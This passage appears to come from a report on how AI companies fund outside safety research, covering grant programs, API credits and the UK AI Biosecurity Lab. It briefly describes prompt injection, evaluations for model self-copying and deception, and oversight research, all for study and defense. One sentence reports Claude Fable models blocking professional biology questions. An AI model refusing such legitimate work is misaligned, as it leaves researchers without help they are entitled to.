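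OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company changes the Spec. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group drawn from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several inputs, so almost three years after the original call, the public could advise on the rules but had no vote on them.

### Consultation without power

The main criticism of Democratic Inputs is that OpenAI asked for the public's views but kept the right to ignore them. In *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, Perrigo (2024) reported for Time that it was uncertain whether public input would ever bind the company, given the competitive pressure on AI developers. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had told him that AI made "mass-scale direct democracy" possible because it could talk to everybody and learn their preferences, but a company can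 know those preferences in detail and still act against them. Perrigo asked in his newsletter what would happen when the public's wishes conflicted with the interests of capital.

OpenAI said in its 2023 call that the experiments were not intended to be binding, "at least for now", and that they would complement government regulation without replacing it. It also listed "participation washing", or consultation for show, among the dangers that applicants should address.

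In the 2024 talk, Lee gave several reasons for sharing decisions. He didn't think any small group could always be trusted to decide well for everyone else, and he expected models to work better abroad if people there helped shape them. He also said legislators would be less likely to take severe action if models behaved as people wanted. That last reason is awkward for OpenAI because it means public input could help a company avoid regulation as well as complement it.

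Lee's best argument was that control over decisions matters more than access to a product, because whoever decides to offer a free tier of a chatbot can also withdraw it. This argument also counts against the public consultation arrangement while OpenAI alone decides whether to continue it.

By 2025 the company had a more practical defense, which was that people who judge one conversation at a time may not consider the effects of millions of people using the same model. A permissive rule that looks harmless in one chat might allow large-scale political manipulation. This is a good reason to have some expert review after a survey, but not to have only the developer's employees do the final review.

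The grantees mostly answered the different question of how to make the consultation better. When a doctor in the audience asked Feng whether the people who select the cases might bring in their own biases, he agreed that this needed care and suggested letting the public submit cases and vote on them. That would give people some control over the agenda. OpenAI kept that control in its 2025 study by choosing the prompts. Two teams, Collective Dialogues and Deliberation at Scale, found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that participants had any influence.

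The critics are right that the public gained no power, but the program had some effect, because the team that came out of it got some changes into the Model Spec. A harder test would be whether OpenAI adopts a popular change that costs it money or that its own staff dislike. Outsiders can start looking for such cases in the examples OpenAI has published of proposals it accepted and declined.

### The Cybersecurity Grant Program

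OpenAI's second program was narrower, aiming both to help defenders use AI and to develop ways of measuring what models can do in cybersecurity. OpenAI offered grants in increments of $10,000, as API credits, cash or an equivalent, and accepted applications on a rolling basis. It preferred practical tools, such as ones that patch vulnerabilities or sort through security alerts, and expected grantees to share their work widely.

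The cybersecurity grant program would not consider offensive projects, but it did not apply this rule strictly. One grant went to MIT researchers who were automating red teaming and studying how AI agents perform in hacking contests, work that defenders need in order to understand the threats they face.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) left selection entirely to the company. Applicants kept the intellectual property in their proposals, and the posted terms gave OpenAI no right to review findings before publication. However, OpenAI could end the arrangement if it decided that a grantee's participation put the company or anyone else at risk of liability or harm. A grantee who found a serious flaw in an OpenAI product might worry that the company would use this clause to end the grant, even if OpenAI never intended to do so.

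OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* lets the company develop or fund similar ideas itself, so a proposal should not contain anything the team needs to keep secret. The form allows up to 3,000 words and asks whether the team wants a full research grant or only credits, and what it could do with different amounts of money. OpenAI accepts revised proposals.

After a year, OpenAI's cybersecurity grant program had received over 600 applications. *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (OpenAI, 2024) described eight projects, five of them at universities. David Wagner's laboratory at Berkeley was working on defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Adam Breuer's group at Dartmouth was trying to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data, without making the model slower or less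 accurate. Researchers at Boston University were improving models' ability to find and fix flaws in code.

Only some of the eight had finished products by then. Mithril Security, a company, had published code and a white paper on running models inside secure hardware, so that even the AI provider's administrators could not see a customer's data. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, an individual grantee, had produced free training materials for journalists and investigators. OpenAI described most of the university projects as work in progress, which is reasonable one year into a program.

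By March 2025, OpenAI had reviewed more than 1,000 applications and funded 28 projects, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). If those projects received the full $1 million, the average grant was about $36,000, less than a tenth of the AI Safety Fund's average award. OpenAI widened the topics to include the security of AI agents and added "microgrants" of API credits for quick experiments.

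### From research grants to product access

The program changed direction in February 2026. OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits through it, according to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and now wanted teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Grantable's listing, *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, quotes OpenAI as saying the program would focus on "large-scale deployment of our models".

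OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first four recipients in April, the security firms Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. Gooding (2026) reports in Socket's announcement, *Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program*, that the grant came with access to models that refuse fewer security requests. A university group that needed to pay a doctoral student would get little from the new version of the program.

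The change did bring better evidence of results. Under a related scheme called Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits and OpenAI look for flaws in open-source software and write fixes. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the web page for its cyber defense products, carries running totals, which rose between two versions of the page:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Codebases under review | 41 | 65 |
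| Issues identified | 858 | 1,885 |
| Patches produced | 263 | 661 |
| Patches accepted | 143 | 458 |

Accepted patches are a more informative measure than the number of issues, because the software's maintainers decide which patches to accept, whereas the issue count includes findings that nobody has confirmed yet. The share of patches accepted rose from 54% to 69%, and some of the rest may still be awaiting a decision.

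OpenAI says its support for this open-source work totals $17 million in credits and direct help. Trail of Bits and Calif also appear among the recipients of the $10 million, so the two sums may overlap, and adding them could count some support twice.

The largest commitment came in September, when OpenAI pledged $1 billion to help water utilities, power companies, local governments and other essential services defend themselves. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) described the offer as subsidized access to OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the offer also covers training and technical support, and the company wants recipients to use the subsidized access within six months.

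This offer may well do more for public safety than any research grant in this section, but it is not research funding. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the offer contains no cash and came on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it classified as a critical cyber risk. Helping defenders is a sensible precaution for a company that releases such a model. It also introduces thousands of organizations to a product they may later pay for. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* found no detailed selection criteria for independent open-source projects.

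### What can be traced

| Program | Announced | Recipients OpenAI named | Evidence of support | Missing from OpenAI's announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | $1 million in cash | All 10 teams | Published code and reports | Payment dates |
| Cybersecurity grants, 2023 to 2025 | $1 million in cash and credits | 8 of 28 projects | Public work from some grantees | Sum per project, split between cash and credits |
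| Cybersecurity credits, 2026 | $10 million in credits | 4 firms | Socket confirmed its award | Sum per firm, credits used |
| Frontline Defenders, 2026 | $1 billion in subsidized access and support | A pilot partner for state and local governments | Too early to judge | Size of the discount, amount used |

Democratic Inputs is the easiest of these programs to check. A nonprofit provided the money, so the nonprofit's 2023 tax return should help, though it would give less detail on teams abroad. OpenAI's code repository, *Democratic inputs*, lists contact information for the teams, who can confirm what they received. Feng has publicly said that the program funded much of his team's work.

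The cybersecurity grants are harder to trace because the terms name a company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, rather than the nonprofit, so the recipients are the best source. Any who received credits could also report how many they used, since unused credits cost the donor nothing and fund no research.

### When a company should run its own call

Speed is the clearest advantage of running a call inside the company. OpenAI planned to choose the Democratic Inputs winners seven weeks after it announced the program, and to receive their reports 14 weeks after that. Applicants to the AI Safety Fund's second round waited 10 months after the deadline for a decision. But although 14 weeks is enough time to build a prototype and try it on 500 people, it is too short to learn whether their views last.

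The results also have a ready user in the company itself, which is an advantage many research grants lack, but this does not guarantee that they will be used quickly. OpenAI took 27 months from the first call to announce changes to the Model Spec based on its public-input research, and those changes came from its own survey.

An in-house call suits problems where the developer and the public want the same answer. For example, OpenAI loses customers if its products are easy to hijack through prompt injection, so it has good reason to fund a strong defense and adopt it. An in-house call suits questions about the developer's own power much less well, because the company can leave them out of the call or decline to act on the answer. The company can also change the program without needing a co-donor or outside board to agree. In 2026, OpenAI turned a fund for research projects into one for deploying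 its models.

A developer could fix part of this with little effort by promising, before it sees any results, to publish the amount of each grant and to answer every recommendation in writing by a fixed date. It would still have the final say, but outsiders could see which recommendations it had rejected and why.

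## Company grants for alignment and evaluation research

In December 2023 OpenAI offered outside researchers $10 million to study how people can control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced the program as a partnership with Eric Schmidt, who also donated to the AI Safety Fund.

Developers usually train a model to behave well by having people rate its answers. OpenAI feared that this would fail once people could no longer judge the answers. For example, a model might write a million lines of complicated code, and nobody could tell whether it was safe to run. The company thought models this capable could arrive within ten years.

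### What the Superalignment call offered

Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply to OpenAI for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, because OpenAI wanted to bring new people into the field. The deadline was February 18, 2024, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of that date.

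Weak-to-strong generalization, an idea from OpenAI's own Superalignment team, was first on the list of research directions. Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a superhuman model, so researchers use a small model in place of the human supervisor. They train a large model on the small one's answers, mistakes included, and check whether the large model outperforms the small one. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* warns that future models may copy human mistakes more readily than today's large models copy a small model's mistakes, so the early results could be too optimistic.

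The call also covered interpretability, including a lie detector for AI, and scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems. Applicants could propose other topics, such as honesty or resistance to attacks.

More than $2 million of the $10 million in grants came from money OpenAI had planned to award as prizes, according to a note on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a recorded talk by Collin Burns of the Superalignment team. The change was probably a good decision for a program meant to attract newcomers, since prizes go only to people who succeed, and they have to support themselves until then.

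OpenAI's grant terms were light. Its *Indirect costs / overhead policy* capped overhead, the share a university takes for buildings and administration, at 10% of a project's direct costs. On a $100,000 grant, that leaves about $91,000 for research, compared with about $67,000 at 50% overhead. OpenAI expected most universities to treat the money as a gift, which usually gives a donor less control than a research contract does. Grantees had to send a short email every quarter and a write-up at the end, and OpenAI expected them to make their results public.

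OpenAI's *Do you have any advice for my grant application?* says the company hoped to give the fellows their computing money directly, so that the students, not their universities, would decide how to use it.

### Who received the money

OpenAI's pages on the program don't give the number of applicants, name the reviewers or list the winners. They do make clear that OpenAI reviewed the applications and selected the winners itself. The best record of recipients is the 2024 tax return of OpenAI's nonprofit, OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which Sam Altman signed 21 months after applications closed. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a funder profile on a grant-search site, itemizes 14 superalignment grants from the nonprofit's filings:

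| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| UC Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two grants) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
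| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| Total | $4,927,000 |

Kindora dates these grants to 2025, but they belong to the 2024 tax year. They are among 22 grants it lists for that year, worth $7.6 million together, and Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc* gives the same number and total for 2024. (Kindora's list also has seven Democratic Inputs grants from the year before, of $100,000 to $110,000 each.)

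The average Superalignment grant was about $352,000, but half were for $200,000 or less, and all were under $1 million, half the maximum. Five well-known universities received 68% of the money. These figures don't show whether the program attracted newcomers, because the list of grants doesn't name the researchers, and a professor at Berkeley or Princeton can be new to alignment.

### How much of it was Schmidt's

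The announcement doesn't include a breakdown of the $10 million between OpenAI and Schmidt. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote, without giving a source, that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organizations.

The tax figures fit that claim fairly well. The nonprofit's $4.9 million in superalignment grants is just under half of the pledge, and the nonprofit can't have paid for much else in the program that year. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists the nonprofit's total expenses for 2024 as $7.78 million, of which the 22 grants account for $7.61 million. The remaining $170,000 would have covered one student fellowship, with almost nothing left for recipients abroad or for running the organization.

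So about $5 million of the pledge either came from somewhere else or was never spent. Schmidt may have paid recipients directly, or OpenAI's for-profit company may have paid for the fellowships. Schmidt doesn't seem to have given through the nonprofit in 2024, because almost all of its $691,000 revenue that year was investment income. But he could have given before the end of 2023, in which case some of the $4.9 million was his.

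The most likely explanation is an even split, with Schmidt's half reaching recipients by another route, but this is a guess. The 2023 and 2024 tax returns of Schmidt's foundations may show whether it is right.

### After OpenAI dissolved the team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, three months after the application deadline. Under the program's timetable, OpenAI was to notify winners by mid-March and pay them about a month later. If OpenAI kept to those dates, it had paid out most of the money before it dissolved the team. The itemized list gives only the year of each payment, so it doesn't show whether that happened.

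At least one grant clearly survived. *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024), a press release dated September 18, announced that Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Virginia, would soon begin his project. The $200,000 listed for Virginia in the tax data is presumably his. He was starting seven months after the deadline, a long wait for a grant described as fast, but university paperwork or the academic calendar could have caused the delay.

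Grantees' main loss was probably contact with OpenAI's researchers, rather than money. The company had promised a Slack workspace shared with its researchers and planned to hold office hours. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the team and are listed as contributors to the announcement, both left OpenAI that May. The company had also hoped to continue the student fellowship after the first year if it went well. The Safety Fellowship that TNW covered in 2026 is a different program, with a five-month term.

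Grants with annual payments were the most exposed to staff departures. OpenAI allowed annual payments case by case, with a light review of progress before each one. By the second year, the people best able to judge that progress had left. A funder can protect grantees by paying short grants in full at the start and, for longer grants, by naming in the agreement who will take over the reviews if the sponsoring team closes.

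It is harder to say what the research achieved. Meng is easy to identify because UVA Engineering still mentioned the grant in 2025, when Forbes put him on its 30 Under 30 Asia list, but the researchers behind the other grants are harder to find. OpenAI asked every grantee for a final write-up, so it should be able to publish a full list of results with very little effort.

### Anthropic's call for evaluations

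In July 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outsiders to develop tests of what AI models can do. The company said in *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* that demand for good safety tests was growing faster than supply.

Anthropic's first priority was tests for its AI Safety Levels, the tiers in its safety policy that set stricter safety and security requirements for models with more dangerous abilities. It wanted to know whether a model could find and exploit software flaws like a sophisticated attacker, help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, do the work of an AI research engineer, or copy itself and acquire money. It also asked for tests of manipulation, deception and other threats to national security.

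Anthropic also wanted tens of thousands of new science questions and tasks that would challenge graduate students, tests in more languages, and software that would let a biologist build an evaluation without writing code. It hoped to run uplift trials with thousands of participants, comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help, and offered to support the recruitment networks and tools that such trials need.

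The call is also a useful guide to building an evaluation. Anthropic advised applicants to write one to five questions, run a model on them and read the transcripts before writing more, because this often shows that a test is too easy or measures the wrong thing. It wanted questions that were not in the training data, and scores from human experts for comparison. It also wanted a high score to convince experts that the model could cause a major incident, but in its experience, experts who saw a high score usually decided the test hadn't been hard enough to worry them.

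That experience is believable, since early tests often were too easy. But it is awkward for a company that pays for tests of its own safety levels. A worrying result can oblige Anthropic to add costly safeguards, and the company can always reply that the test needs revising again. An evaluator can guard against this by writing down, before running the model, which score would count as dangerous and why.

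Anthropic's own team chose the projects, reviewing proposals as they arrived and contacting the applicants it liked. Those applicants could then refine their tests with the company's specialists. The call gave no budget, range of grant sizes or deadline. In 2026, two years after the launch, the page still listed no recipients or grant amounts, so readers cannot tell from it how much Anthropic spent or how many applicants it turned down. The best way to find recipients is therefore to check the acknowledgements in evaluation papers.

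The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* also pointed out at the launch that Anthropic hadn't made clear how it would share the finished tests with the rest of the industry. Sharing them has a drawback, because a test loses its value if its questions leak into training data. But a funder can keep the questions private and still publish the evaluator's name, the grant's size and a description of the method. If Anthropic keeps all of this to itself, the arrangement is closer to buying a service than to funding research.

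### OpenAI's mental health grants

OpenAI's safety systems group ran the company's next large research call in December 2025, on AI and mental health. The program offered grants of $5,000 to $100,000, up to a total of $2 million, and gave for-profit applicants low priority (OpenAI, 2025). The Superalignment program had capped overhead at 10%, but this one let institutions charge their usual rates, so a university could keep a sizable part of an already small grant.

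Applications were open for only 18 days. OpenAI was particularly interested in projects that paired technical researchers with clinicians or people who had experienced mental illness. Such partnerships are hard to form that quickly, so existing teams had an advantage.

OpenAI received more than 1,000 entries and planned to notify the winners by January 15, four weeks after the deadline. On January 28, it confirmed that it had notified them, but its update didn't include their names or number. If the average grant was $50,000 and OpenAI spent the full $2 million, there would be 40 winners, or about 4% of entries. The money came from OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company, so unlike the Superalignment grants, these won't appear in the nonprofit's tax return.

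OpenAI suggested nine topics, including how people in different cultures express distress, how models handle slang, how a chatbot should speak to teenagers or people who are grieving, and how models respond to images connected with eating disorders. Research on most of these would help the company improve its safeguards, and OpenAI stated in the call that the results should inform its safety work.

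None of the nine topics directly covers whether heavy use of a chatbot makes some people ill. Applicants could propose that question, but $100,000 is very little for a study that follows enough people for long enough to answer it. The program seems well designed for producing datasets and guidelines, but not for finding out how much harm the product does.

### The policy grants of August 2026

OpenAI's global affairs department ran the next call. In April 2026 it published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of proposals for sharing the gains from AI and preparing for its risks, and offered grants to people who would work on the proposals. On August 17 it announced 14 winners, who share $1 million in cash (about $71,000 per project on average) and up to $1 million in API credits. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes every project but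 doesn't give the individual amounts.

This is only partly safety funding. Nine of the projects are about economic opportunity, and cover subjects such as tax, employee benefits and electricity supply. Of the five on resilience, three deal with risks from advanced AI:

- The Institute for Security and Technology is defining warning signs and a response plan for AI systems that improve themselves without control.
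- The Nuclear Threat Initiative is studying whether countries can legally share information about AI and biological risks, and designing a way to do it.
- The Council on Strategic Risks is training national security professionals in AI safety, partly through contact with AI labs.

If all the projects received equal shares, those three would get about $214,000 in cash in total. A tally of developer support for safety research should include roughly that amount rather than the $2 million in the announcement.

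The success rate is also uncertain. OpenAI reported more than 400 responses, which would mean it funded about 3.5% of them. But it had already reached that number on June 9, when it stopped taking submissions by email, and its application form was open until June 28. The 400 may therefore include people who only sent comments and leave out some who applied later.

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) asked applicants for at most 1,300 words on their aims, methods and plans, and required them to name the OpenAI proposal that their project would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". As *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) points out, the winners come from across the political spectrum. They include both the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute. This makes a party-political bias unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a bias toward OpenAI's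 commercial interests. OpenAI has a commercial stake in some of the questions under study, such as how states should supply power to data centers and whether people should have a "Right to AI".

### Fast decisions or peer review

| Call | Open for | Decision | Responses | Awards in public records | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | About two months | Promised within 4 weeks of deadline | Not stated | 14 | $102,000 to $950,000 |
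| Anthropic evaluations | No deadline | Rolling | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| Mental health grants | 18 days | Within 40 days of deadline | Over 1,000 | None | $5,000 to $100,000 |
| Policy grants | 47 days | 50 days after deadline | Over 400 | 14 | About $71,000 in cash on average |

OpenAI made decisions much faster than the AI Safety Fund did in its second round. None of the four calls mentions review by outside experts, which helps explain the speed. Giving up outside review for speed is reasonable for small grants, since a bad choice wastes little money.

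Reviewing applications quickly still takes a lot of labor. If two people each spend 20 minutes on every one of 1,000 applications, the reading alone takes about 670 hours, or 17 weeks of full-time work for one person. A manager who wants answers in four weeks needs at least four full-time reviewers or a much shorter initial application form.

Large grants justify a slower process. For the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cut more than 800 applications to 101 before asking for full proposals. A company could do the same for grants above perhaps $300,000 and pay two outside reviewers to read each finalist's proposal. That threshold would have covered only five of the 14 known Superalignment grants, but more than two-thirds of the money.

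### Many small grants or a few large ones

OpenAI's fellowship offered graduate students $150,000 for a year. By that rough measure, Berkeley's $950,000 grant could support six students for a year, while the smaller Michigan grant could not support one. Alignment research often needs a group that stays together for several years, so the larger grants were probably better suited to the Superalignment team's purpose.

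Small grants work for small products, such as a dataset of slang that safety filters miss, which is reasonable to buy for $50,000. OpenAI had also used grants of $10,000 to $100,000 to fund research on AI agents. *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reported those grants alongside the Superalignment program. Small grants also create less dependence, because a large think tank can risk annoying a donor that gives it $71,000.

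A grant manager who can't tell in advance which projects deserve more money could make small awards first and keep half the budget to extend the best ones. This would also give newcomers a way in. But the funder has to commit the second-stage budget at the start. OpenAI hoped to continue the Superalignment fellowship and said it was exploring ways to expand the mental health program, but grantees can't plan around either statement.

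### Named problems or an open call

Naming specific problems in a call for proposals saves time for both applicants and the funder. A biosecurity group could tell within minutes whether its work fitted Anthropic's list, and the company would get a test it could use. But the list reflects what the funder, or sometimes a single team, already thinks is important. The Superalignment call put that team's newest idea first, and five months later the team no longer existed. Researchers who had changed direction to follow it then had to find their next grant from someone with other priorities.

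OpenAI tried to avoid this in both of its research calls by accepting topics that weren't on its lists. The effect is hard to judge without knowing how many winning proposals were on unlisted topics. A firmer version would reserve a fixed share of the money, perhaps a quarter, for unlisted topics and have people outside the company choose those proposals.

The policy grants will be a small test of how much freedom researchers have when the funder names the problem. OpenAI invited applicants to challenge its proposals as well as develop them, and the 14 project reports are due in 2027. If none of them describes a serious fault in any of OpenAI's ideas, outsiders will have good reason to ask how the company chose the winners.

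## Giving credits, model access and fellowships instead of cash

Up to half of the $2 million in OpenAI's policy grants was API credits, and some programs offer no cash at all. Non-cash support suits researchers whose universities already pay their salaries. It also suits the developer, which can provide it by changing an account balance. But it is harder to value than cash, and the company can usually take it back.

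### From application to expiry

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, a typical credit scheme, gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits to study how to deploy AI responsibly, how to reduce its risks and how it affects society. According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need an active affiliation with a university or other research organization, though nonprofits that do research can also apply. The affiliation requirement excludes people who work entirely on their own, including some alignment researchers.

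OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December. Its staff check that the proposal fits the program and that the applicant and institution are genuine. Successful applicants get their credits four to six weeks after the review, so someone who applies in early April may have to wait until August to start. The credits work on any public model and expire after 12 months. OpenAI doesn't extend them or move them to a new university, so a researcher who changes jobs has to apply again.

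How much research $1,000 pays for depends on the study. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), $1,000 buys 100 million tokens. Running a 322-question test like SecureBio's ten times, at 5,000 tokens per answer, would use about 16 million tokens and cost $161. But an AI agent might use 2 million tokens on one attempt at a software task, so $1,000 would pay for only 50 attempts.

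Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program is specifically for safety and alignment research. In 2024, researchers applied by emailing two or three sentences about their plans, and Anthropic promised to reply within a few business days, according to its *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?*. By 2025, Anthropic was getting thousands of applications a month and reviewing them on the first Monday of each month, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*. Anthropic doesn't give participants access to nonpublic or experimental models.

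Anthropic has a similar program for scientists, with larger published sums. It at first offered them up to $20,000 in credits for six months. In August 2026 it was offering up to $50,000 per project, according to *Expanding support for scientists*.

The rules of Anthropic's science program are an example of the terms that can come with a company's credits. Anthropic chooses the winners at its sole discretion and can cancel the program at any time, and applicants give up any claim against it if it does. Winners must take part in surveys and interviews, and they let Anthropic use their names and photographs in advertising forever. These terms would be awkward for someone whose research is about Anthropic, though they are tolerable for a biologist who wants help analyzing data.

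Google's nearest equivalent is the Gemini Academic Program, which offers credits and higher rate limits (more requests per minute) to faculty, staff and PhD students. Safety is one of several subjects the program lists under evaluations and benchmarks. Google reviews applications monthly and can remove the credits at its discretion, according to its *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*.

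Google also gives credits for its cloud computing service, and in 2024 PhD students could apply for up to $1,000. Applicants send a proposal and a cost estimate, and usually hear back in six to eight weeks, according to Google's *Application guidelines*. Cloud credits are more flexible than API credits because researchers can use the rented computers to run an open-weight model and study its internals.

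Microsoft no longer runs its main credit program for academic work on AI models. Microsoft's *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2023) offered up to $20,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud service. Winners heard on September 22 and had about four months, until January 31, to use the credits. Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* marks the program as finished and points to a successor. The new program focuses on AI agents and works with academics through "Grand Challenges", according to Microsoft's *Agentic AI Research and Innovation*.

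| Program | Maximum | Review | Credits last |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access | $1,000 | Quarterly | 12 months |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access | Not stated | Monthly | Not stated |
| Anthropic AI for Science | $50,000 per project | Monthly | 6 months under the earlier $20,000 limit |
| Gemini Academic Program | Not stated | Monthly | At Google's discretion |
| Google Cloud research credits | $1,000 for PhD students (2024) | 6 to 8 weeks | Not stated |
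| Microsoft, fall 2023 call | $20,000 | 10 days | About 4 months |

Companies have made much larger offers for research in general. Microsoft offered up to three projects $3.5 million each in Azure credits through a US government pilot for sharing AI resources, according to the University of Central Florida's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025). The university posted the notice in August 2025, and winners had to use the credits by June 15, 2026. A project that started in October would have had to use over $400,000 in credits a month to use them all, so some may well have expired. In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 academics free use of its most advanced models through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Neither offer was specifically for safety research, so a tally of safety funding should leave both out.

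### What $50,000 of credits is worth

If a developer gives a laboratory credits worth $50,000 at list price, the cost to the developer depends on how many the laboratory uses before they expire and how much of that usage it would otherwise have bought. The developer loses the full price of the usage the laboratory would have bought anyway. For the rest of the usage, it loses only what it costs to serve the requests.

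In symbols, let U be the list value of the credits used and b the share of that usage the laboratory would have bought anyway. Let c be the cost of serving a dollar's worth of usage, and v the amount of cash the laboratory would accept in place of a dollar's worth of extra usage. Then:

- Cost to the developer = U × [b + (1 − b) × c]
- Value to the laboratory = U × [b + (1 − b) × v]

The table gives three cases, with v at 50 cents throughout. All the inputs are assumptions and don't describe any company's actual margins.

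| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits used | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Share the laboratory would have bought anyway (b) | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Cost of serving $1 of usage (c) | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.70 |
| Cost to the developer | $5,000 | $22,000 | $42,500 |
| Value to the laboratory | $12,500 | $25,000 | $37,500 |

In the middle case, the laboratory uses $40,000 of its $50,000 in credits. The developer loses $10,000 in sales, because the laboratory would have bought that much usage anyway, and spends $12,000 serving the other $30,000, for a total cost of $22,000. The laboratory would do equally well with $25,000 in cash, so the gift is worth about half its announced value but still more than the developer loses. This is the best argument for credits, because a developer that would hesitate to give $25,000 in cash may willingly give $50,000 in credits.

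The argument fails when computing power is scarce. Serving a grantee costs the developer little more than electricity if its chips would otherwise sit idle, but if paying customers are waiting for them, every free request displaces a sale and c gets close to a dollar. In the high case, the developer gives up $42,500 to provide something worth $37,500 to the grantee, so both would do better with a cash grant of $40,000.

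A laboratory that receives credits still needs other money for salaries, study participants and access to rival companies' models. The rival models matter because researchers learn much more from a safety test when they run it on several companies' models. Credits also don't buy model weights. With only API access, a researcher can see a model's answers but usually not how it produced them, and can't repeat the experiment once the company retires the model.

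A fund that mixes cash and credits should therefore report them separately. The most useful figure for credits is the amount recipients had used when the credits expired, which the developer already has in its billing records. An applicant who can choose between the two could use the formula to decide how much cash to accept in place of credits.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

On October 24, 2026, the British government announced an organization that will use advanced AI to defend against biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives a total of up to £300 million, of which £100 million is government money. The rest comes from two developers:

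- OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits. It will also give the laboratory access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense program.
- Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share isn't cash. The announcement didn't name a director or site, or give a start date or a time period for the £100 million. Nvidia had made a similar offer that month, pledging $250 million of computing power to AI safety research in the UK.

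So only a third of the £300 million can pay salaries. If the laboratory employs 150 people at a full cost of £150,000 each per year, the government's money would last about four and a half years. To use £200 million of credits in that time, each employee would have to use about £300,000 worth a year. That is more than twice what Anthropic budgets for each of its research fellows' computing, which is about $15,000 a month, or roughly £134,000 a year. Large teams of AI agents could use that much, and partner institutions may share the credits. Part of Anthropic's contribution is also staff time rather than credits. But if the laboratory turns out smaller, or the credits expire sooner, much of the pledge could go unused.

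The companies' cost is probably well below £200 million. If they gave up 44% of the announced value, as the developer did in the middle case above, it would be £88 million, less than the government is putting in. This figure is only an illustration, because the companies haven't published what the credits will cost them.

Model access may be worth more to this laboratory than the credits. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable models blocked professional questions on biology and drug development because the answers could also help an attacker, so most researchers in the field had to use its Opus models instead, however much money they had. The company was working with the US government on a program to give life scientists access to its stronger Mythos-class models.

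The drawback is that the laboratory will depend on its donors. Staff will build their tools around OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and when the credits run out, the laboratory must either pay for more or rebuild its tools. Its remit includes biological risks that AI creates, so it may also have to tell ministers that one of those models makes a biological attack easier. The Cabinet Office describes the laboratory as an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and the third sector. It hasn't yet named the members, so it isn't clear whether the two companies will have seats.

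Little of this is safety research in the usual sense. The laboratory's first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. This work is valuable, and AI may make it more urgent, but it doesn't involve checking whether a donor's model is safe.

### Access to data about how people use AI

Researchers can't answer some questions without information that only the developer holds. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research*, 2026). The groups were a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Each designed its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations.

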